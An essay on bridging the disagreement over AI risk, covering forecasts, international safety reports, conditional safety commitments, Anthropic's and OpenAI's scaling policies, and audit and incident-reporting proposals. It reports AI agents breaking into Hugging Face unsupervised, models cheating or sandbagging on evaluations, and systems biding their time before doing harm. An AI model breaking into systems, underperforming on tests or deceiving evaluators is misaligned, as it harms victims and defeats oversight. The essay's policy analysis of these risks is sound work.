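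When the essay appeared, the three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon, because they think a system can acquire such abilities only through long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace. They accept that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. This commitment is fairly clear, but testing it could take ten years.

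The condition makes the second statement close to true by definition, because a system defined as able to do almost anything as well as the best people, and more cheaply, could hardly leave the economy normal. The boundary between the two statements is also blurred. The AI 2027 team says in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. One reader asked about a world in which AI does 60–70% of the work of AI research but people still have to supply the ideas. That world has no strong AGI, but it might be changing too fast to count as normal.

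### What 2026 has already tested

Most of the essay's forecasts are for 2027 to 2029, but events in 2026 bear on several of them.

One expectation is that before strong AGI, AI will mostly function as a tool and won't be able to operate autonomously for long periods. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face kept up their attack for days without a person directing each step. Nobody claims that they were strong AGI. The expectation doesn't specify how long "long periods" are, and the agents might not have lasted long against competent security staff. Even so, they did more without supervision than most people would have expected from a tool.

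Both sides also expected that by early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently. By 2026, the Los Angeles Times was describing systems solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The forecast now looks less likely to hold, though whether these results count as independent scientific discoveries depends on how much of the work people did and whether mathematics is a science.

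The statements about safety have proved more accurate. The break-in was misaligned behaviour that the developer failed to catch in time. The essay warned of this when it advised against relying on alignment as the only defence. OpenAI's use of an unreleased prototype shows how much can happen inside a company before outsiders find out, although it wasn't a secret leap in capability.

These shared predictions do not help to decide between the two worldviews, because each outcome counts equally for or against both. If the two sides expect the same events over the next few years, the likelihood ratio for most of those events is close to 1, and observing them will do little to settle the dispute before the end of the decade. The group was aware of the problem and planned to develop measurements that would show earlier which future was coming. Those measurements could matter more than the list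 of agreements, because a result could count against one side without counting against the other.

### Common ground proposed from outside

The opponents wrote the joint essay themselves, whereas researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed common ground for other people. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that polarized arguments about AGI are getting in the way of concrete planning. They propose that everyone work towards two interdependent conditions that they consider necessary for humanity to enjoy the benefits of AI. One is a way for people and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their lives. The other is an international security arrangement that keeps rival powers stable enough to build that coexistence.

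*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026) introduces a Chinese version of the paper for a centre at Fudan University. Yuan thinks the debate between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat obscures the question of which options humanity has to keep open. The Chinese editors were most impressed by the claim that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures that end their ability to govern themselves. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes a related aim, to get past disagreements over definitions and consider practical consequences.

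Nearly everyone in the dispute could accept the goal of keeping human control, but its usefulness is limited because it can be used to support opposite policies. Soares thinks people can keep control only if nobody builds superintelligence. A supporter of faster development could reply that a country that slows down will lose control to a rival that doesn't. The proposal is more promising for governments than for the concerned and the sceptics, because two rival states can both want to avoid domination by each other, or by a machine, without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

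### The International AI Safety Report

Joint fact-finding is more ambitious than a joint statement because the experts have to describe the evidence in enough detail for others to use it. The largest example is the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes how the interim version of May 2024 was produced.

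A group of writers from different fields and regions summarized published research. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations could then comment on the drafts and record dissent. The chair had full editorial control, so no government could block a sentence or force one in. The Irish representative dissented in a brief note, calling the general tone "excessively negative".

This arrangement allows a report to appear quickly and contain definite conclusions. However, Bengio is one of the best-known people on the concerned side, so sceptics can suspect that the person making the final decisions had already made up his mind. Printing dissent helps only a little if it is about tone. Readers can't tell from the Irish note which claims were too negative or what evidence would support milder ones. Asking dissenters to name the claim they reject and propose other wording would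 be more useful and take almost no extra effort.

The report deals with larger disagreements by describing the range of opinion. The first full edition, published in January 2025, said that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest probability but deserves attention because it would be so serious. The second edition, published in February 2026, similarly treats three paths for AI progress up to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short; it could continue at its recent pace; or it could speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

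That range fairly reflects expert opinion, but it is wide enough to include the views in both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. It also gives no probabilities, and "some experts" could mean 5% of them or 45%. A government official can usefully learn from it that informed people disagree, but can't tell whether they disagree less than they did a year earlier.

Pouget and colleagues mention other limits of the interim version. It covered only general-purpose AI and only its risks, although many governments care at least as much about its benefits. It also had no way to use confidential information from companies, which hold much of the best evidence. OpenAI, for example, held such evidence after the break-in at Hugging Face.

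### Carnegie's proposal for two reports

Pouget and colleagues drew on a July 2024 workshop held by Carnegie and an Oxford research group. They concluded that no single report can be fast, scientifically rigorous, open to every country and politically accepted, because improving one quality tends to worsen another. Involving more governments, for example, makes a report more legitimate but also causes delays and bargaining over the text. They therefore recommended two separate reports.

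| | United Nations report | Independent report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A broad range of AI's risks and benefits | Risks from the most advanced AI |
| Who controls the text | Scientists and governments together | Independent academics |
| Frequency | Every few years | At least once a year |
| Main strength | Governments are more likely to accept it | It can keep up with research and discuss uncertain scenarios |
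| Main weakness | Slow and open to political pressure | Less political weight |

The UN report is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Their approval makes it awkward for a government to reject the findings later, but a full cycle takes five to seven years. A seven-year cycle that began with the release of ChatGPT would end in late 2029. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic to reach a compromise.

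The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation is at the other extreme. Governments help to prepare its reports but don't approve them. Pouget and colleagues think this approach would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly settled and the committee avoids economic questions.

They found no ideal host for the independent report. The national AI safety institutes know the technology but belong to a few mostly wealthy countries. The OECD produces technical reports every year but has only 38 members, not including China. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, is less politically contentious but has less secure funding. Whichever body hosted the report, the UN could formally request the findings and share advisers with that body. Neither report should be held back for the other, and no one should try to make their conclusions match.

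Keeping the reports separate would protect the scientists when they judge how likely different futures are, which is when they most need protection. But the two reports could disagree. If the independent report were more alarming than the one governments had approved, people concerned about the risk would quote one official source and sceptics the other. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly instead created a panel of 40 scientists who serve in a personal capacity, which is closer to the purely scientific UN body that Pouget and colleagues had advised against.

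### Whether more science narrows the dispute

Daniel Sarewitz's argument that more research can make a controversy worse is a challenge to every joint assessment. It goes roughly like this:

1. Different sciences study different parts of a complicated problem, and each produces sound findings about its own part.
2. Which findings matter most depends on what people value and how they see the problem.
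3. Each side can therefore find good science that supports it.
4. Further research gives both sides more to cite, and the technical quarrel hides the disagreement over values that was driving the dispute.

Genetically modified crops are one of Sarewitz's examples. Molecular biologists, who study how a gene works inside a plant, tend to be reassuring, while ecologists, who study how plants spread and interbreed, tend to be more cautious. Both groups have their facts right. Sarewitz thinks people should argue openly about values and decide what they want before asking scientists how to achieve it.

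Pouget and colleagues hold that a shared scientific picture has been necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though it doesn't guarantee cooperation. "Necessary" may be too strong, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the science was complete. But shared measurements helped to end the ozone dispute, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that more science makes disputes worse. The Dutch parliament's review of integration policy fits Sarewitz's argument better.

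Sarewitz's argument applies best where values drive a dispute. Disagreement over the size of the risk seems to come mostly from forecasts and causal claims, which research can in principle improve. His third step is still a serious problem for AI, because both sides cite the Hugging Face break-in. A joint report on the incident could settle any remaining questions about what the agents did, but not how surprised people should be. Values matter more in the disagreement over a long pause, so Sarewitz's advice to discuss them first looks sound there.

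The International AI Safety Report could provide better evidence than either side has now on whether a shared baseline brings people closer together. Its writers and national representatives all work from the same material, so if each of them gave probabilities every year for a few events happening by set dates, and the report printed the full spread of answers, readers could see whether their views were converging. Pouget and colleagues single out the likelihood of future scenarios as a subject on which political interests can dilute the findings, so the exercise would be safer in a report that governments do not have to approve.

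## Agreement on procedure without agreement on risk

AI companies and governments keep making decisions about AI while experts disagree about the danger. People who will never agree on the size of the risk may still agree on a next step, such as whom a company must tell when its AI agents break into someone else's computers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why.

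### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

Some people want to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, some because ecosystems depend on those species, and some because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can all support the same law. Sunstein thinks judges and legislators depend on agreements like this far more than they notice.

One of Sunstein's examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence on how small changes in punishment affected crime. The commission gave up on a general theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*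 (1995), he describes the technique as moving to a more particular question whenever people disagree about an abstract one.

This kind of agreement is attractive mainly because the losing side loses less. People who lose a narrow argument "lose a decision, but not the world", since nobody has declared their deepest beliefs wrong and they may win next time.

People can also agree on a principle while disagreeing about what it requires. Legislators often do this when they tell an agency to leave "a margin of safety", and the agency's staff then have to decide what that means. Similarly, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen could both agree that "AI should be safe" without resolving their disagreement about what that requires.

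Sunstein acknowledges that people can agree on a bad outcome, and that relying on average past criminal sentences may preserve past prejudice. He also had mainly judges in mind, who have to decide a case, usually soon. A legislature can keep arguing, and Sunstein accepts that big theories have a proper place in democratic politics. Anyone who wants a narrow agreement on AI therefore has to explain why acting now is better than continuing to argue.

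*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied the idea to researchers who focus on AI's present harms and those who focus on its long-term dangers. Stix and Maas think it is suitable when a matter is urgent and nobody can settle the dispute soon. For example, both groups might support limits on publishing research that others could misuse. The first group would be worried about criminals exploiting today's models, and the second would be worried that open publication might one day spread far more dangerous ones.

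Their most encouraging precedent is the group of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. They agreed on concrete policy goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. But these scientists already wanted the same policy. The AI ethics and AI safety communities are in a similar position. Bristow and colleagues list competitive pressure and weak accountability among the causes of harm that both want to address, but people who are concerned about catastrophic risk have less in common with those who are sceptical of it.

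Stix and Maas see several drawbacks to such agreements. An agreement that leaves the underlying dispute unresolved may break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. Suppose two legislators vote to make companies report serious AI incidents, one expecting the reports to justify a pause and the other expecting them to show that no pause is needed. They will disagree as soon as an alarming report arrives. A hasty agreement on one policy may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. If the parties agree only on "responsible AI development", and not on a certification scheme with named tests, companies can carry on as before.

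The objection that these agreements hide a conflict that will return later is partly true. But when the two legislators do clash, they will have the reports to argue about, which is an improvement. They can limit the damage by stating in the law what it leaves open and when they will review it. Stix and Maas also acknowledge that they assume AI policy is urgent, which sceptics dispute.

### How a conditional commitment works

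A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated event or test result occurs. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), by Holden Karnofsky, explains the idea with a five-part example about chemical and biological weapons.

1. The trigger is a dangerous capability. In the example, a model can guide someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The trigger is met if that person would have a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe.
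2. The test measures how close a model is to the trigger.
3. The tester runs the test and interprets the result. This may be the company itself, a government institute or an outside auditor.
4. The response is what the company must do once a model reaches the trigger. Here it must prevent even determined users from getting such advice, and store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. If it can't do both, it must not release the model or even keep it.
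5. Enforcement is whatever makes the company keep its promise, such as oversight by its board, an outside audit or a law.

The test is the hardest part to design, because researchers can't give novices the model and see whether they can build the weapon. They can instead ask volunteers to carry out similar laboratory work on a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat program to find out where novices need help. Both take a long time, so testers mostly ask the model questions about biology and chemistry that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the trigger, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

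Testers also have to work hard to get a model's best performance, because a different prompt or an extra tool may reveal an ability it seemed to lack. To allow for mistakes, a company can promise to respond when tests suggest the capability is near, before anyone has shown it is present.

Karnofsky expected companies to begin with voluntary promises, and thought laws based on the ones that worked might follow in about two years. That forecast has partly come true. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules under which leading developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. But a company that has to publish a framework may still be free to choose what triggers action and how it responds.

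### Why both sides can sign

An example with invented figures shows how the bargain works. Suppose the safeguards in a conditional commitment would cost $5 billion and, if a model reached the trigger, would prevent $25 billion of damage on average. Testing costs $50 million whatever the result. A sceptic puts the chance that any model will reach the trigger at 2%, and a concerned person puts it at 40%.

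| | Sceptic | Concerned person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model reaches the trigger | 2% | 40% |
| Expected cost of the commitment | $150 million | $2.05 billion |
| Expected damage prevented | $500 million | $10 billion |
| Cost of adopting the safeguards now | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Both the sceptic and the concerned person gain from signing. The sceptic expects to pay for the tests and probably nothing else. The concerned person gets a commitment to adopt safeguards if the danger appears. The sceptic would refuse a proposal to adopt the safeguards now, because they would cost ten times the damage they would be expected to prevent.

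The bargain depends on how accurate the test is. If the test misses the capability half the time, the concerned person's expected net gain falls from $7.95 billion to $3.95 billion, which is less than the $5 billion from adopting the safeguards now. If it raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless models, the sceptic's expected cost rises by $490 million, and the commitment costs more than it is worth. So even if they agree on everything else, the concerned person will want a test that rarely misses the capability, while the sceptic will want few false alarms.

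The table also assumes that both people expect the same damage once a model reaches the trigger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, the two groups disagreed more about the effects of capable AI than about how capable AI would become. A trigger based on general ability would therefore not address their main disagreement, and a sceptic who thought such AI harmless would have no reason to agree to a response. The groups' estimates were much closer for extinction through misuse, so a model's ability to help with weapons is a more promising trigger.

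### Where the disagreement returns

The parties first have to choose the triggers. SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, recommends setting thresholds in advance so that people don't get used to a danger that grows slowly. Its possible warning signs include computing power, dangerous abilities, job losses, lawsuits and the spread of fake content. A list this long gives everyone a sign they care about, but some of the signs will appear in most years, and the parties will then argue about whether they matter. The paper also raises the questions of who should watch for the signs and who decides whether a risk is worth taking, which are as contentious as the risk itself.

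Karnofsky accepts that conditional commitments suit sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Such commitments would do little about a gradual loss of human influence, which has no obvious trigger.

Then someone has to judge whether a model has met the trigger. METR's three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. People who expect a treacherous turn worry more that a dangerous model will do badly in tests on purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

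Finally, the company has to keep its promise. The promise is easy to make while the trigger is far away, but once the company has a very capable model, keeping it may mean giving up sales. Two companies reached or approached that point in 2026.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. The policy set out levels of safeguards that models would need as they became more capable. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models got ahead of its safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a version without that pledge.

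The policy always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, but many people had understood the pledge as unconditional. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

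Anthropic (2026) said that thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial was finished. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Because it was uncertain itself, it had only a weak case to put to them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that agreed triggers will eventually settle the dispute about risk.

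Anthropic's other main reason was competition. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned might also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone, and RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

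The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make a weapon far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more of the model's uses. It recommends that the industry also adopt security that would probably have to withstand attempts at theft by hostile states. Under the old policy, the company started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

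In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The policy requires outsiders to review a report only in narrow circumstances, so the company mostly evaluates itself.

The old policy did push Anthropic to build filters against requests for help with weapons, and in May 2025 the company activated its stricter safeguards without waiting for proof that its models needed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. But those safeguards came at what Anthropic calls a reasonable cost, and the company dropped its pledge when it foresaw burdens it was unwilling to bear alone. Self-enforced commitments can evidently speed up precautions that a company finds manageable, but they don't reliably predict what it will do when keeping them would mean falling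 behind.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that nobody would keep. They note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to pause. They are probably right about Anthropic's options, but that does little to reassure people who had relied on the pledge. In the earlier example, a promise with even odds of being broken is worth the same to the concerned person as a test that misses half of all dangerous models. By 8 July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Revisions let a company correct its mistakes, but outsiders find it hard to hold the company to a policy that changes every month or so.

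### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades dangerous capabilities, and "Critical" is the highest grade. Under the version that Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. A Critical risk that safeguards couldn't reduce would therefore have stopped development. OpenAI has since revised the framework.

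On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that this was its first model to do so. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organizations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's full abilities.

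OpenAI thus declared that a model had reached a threshold even though it had reason to keep quiet, which counts against the fear that companies will never make such declarations. But its incentive to keep quiet was weaker than it looks, because the declaration didn't prevent a release and calling a model critically capable may also attract customers.

A sceptic can say that the commitment worked: Astra reached the threshold, OpenAI restricted the dangerous uses, and customers got a useful product. A concerned person can reply that a developer ought to stop when a model reaches the top of a danger scale, and that two days is a very short time between an alarm and a release. Who is right depends on how much the safeguards reduced the risk. OpenAI defined the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it, chose the response and judged whether it was good enough. Its judgement may have been sound,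 but someone who didn't already trust OpenAI would want outsiders to try to get around the restrictions and publish how often they succeeded.

### Measures that need no shared estimate

Anthropic and OpenAI could each judge their own promises because few outsiders can see what happens inside an AI company. Several proposals from 2026 would let more outsiders see inside, and people can support them without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

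| Measure | Who supports it | Their differing reasons | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Concerned people and many sceptics | Early warning of loss of control; evidence of actual harms for courts and regulators | Yes, for large developers in California |
| Outside evaluators inside laboratories | Anthropic and OpenAI | A check on dangerous models; credibility with the public and with rivals | No, these are public pledges |
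| Independent audits | Karnofsky, SCAI and backers of Illinois SB 315 | Proof that companies keep their promises; a more predictable duty than a licence or a pause | Only where a law or contract requires them |
| White House accord | President Trump and six companies | Self-policing in place of regulation; a first step towards outside checks | No |
| US–China incident channel | Both governments | Fear of an accident; fear of mistaking an accident for an attack | It depends on each government's willingness to use it |

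Incident reporting is probably the easiest of these to agree on. Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen want society to respond to harms as they appear, which it can't do if companies conceal them. People worried about catastrophic risk want to hear about near misses before a disaster. Companies can report only what they notice, however, and OpenAI missed the significance of early signs that its agents were probing Hugging Face. The law also has to define an incident, and a definition limited to injuries and large losses would exclude many of the events that most concern people worried about catastrophe.

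Outside evaluators could find some of what companies miss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed three steps towards slower development: placing such evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. That step needs the least agreement about risk, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. Coordination on pace would delay products, and Mark Zuckerberg indicated that he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. The pause that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed needs still more agreement, because it would take effect immediately, regardless of test results.

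How much evaluators achieve will depend on the terms they work under. If the company pays them, decides what they see and can stop them from publishing, they may add little to its own reports. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and let METR report the cheating, but another company might not.

An evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules or the law. A company with a weak policy can therefore pass an audit even if its model is dangerous. Anthropic already has an outsider check each year whether it has followed its main procedures, but argues that broader reviews are not yet feasible because no well-established organizations exist to do them. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to hire such organizations would encourage people to set them up. SCAI adds that auditors should have no conflicts of interest, which is difficult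 if they depend on a few large clients. A legislature can require independent audits instead of leaving the decision to companies, an approach associated with Illinois's SB 315. A statute can also bind developers that have made no commitments, provided they fall within its scope.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is a clear case of agreement without shared reasons. Amodei had just called for a slower pace, while Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. By Stix and Maas's standard it is partly concrete,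 because outsiders can check whether a company has appointed an auditor, but "internal controls" is too vague to check in the same way.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. If AI agents broke into a foreign network during a test, the intrusion might look like a deliberate attack by a government, and a quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation. Each government could want this whatever it believes about the risk of extinction. But a government may hesitate to report an accident that reveals what its companies are building, and the other government may not believe the explanation.

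### Too weak or too burdensome

People who think catastrophe is likely object that reports and audits don't stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Conditional commitments are meant to prevent that, and *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would extend them to governments, which would act together once tests found an intolerable capability. A commenter asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to stop in time. The question is fair given how uncertain Anthropic was about its models' biological abilities. A wide safety margin would help, but the parties would have to agree on how wide, and someone who expects sudden progress will want a margin that amounts to a pause. Karnofsky concedes that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

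Weak measures can also take the place of stronger ones. A president who has just signed an accord with six companies can tell Congress that the problem is being handled. People worried about catastrophic risk have to weigh this possibility against the chance that the accord's auditors will find something that makes a law easier to pass.

Sceptics object that even modest procedures cost money and protect large companies. A $2 million audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 million, but one that brings in $20 billion would hardly notice it. Anthropic recommends sparing small developers unnecessary burdens, which would answer most of this objection as long as small developers can't build the most dangerous models. Karnofsky expects any given capability to become cheaper over time, so exempting small developers might not stay safe for long.

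Sceptics also complain that careful companies will follow the rules while careless ones ignore them and move ahead. Anthropic made much the same argument when it dropped its pledge. The complaint is strongest against voluntary promises and costly pauses, and weaker against a reporting law that covers every large developer, since writing up an incident is unlikely to make any of them fall behind.

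Legislators could compromise by making a law's future depend on what auditors find. For example, a reporting and audit law might expire after three years if auditors found no serious failures, and automatically become stricter if they found any. Sceptics would expect the law to expire and people worried about catastrophic risk would expect it to become stricter, so both could vote for it. Legislators would have to define a serious failure beforehand and let someone independent of the companies decide whether one had occurred. Nate Soares would probably still object to the expiry date, because an AI system waiting for an opportunity to do harm could behave well for three years.
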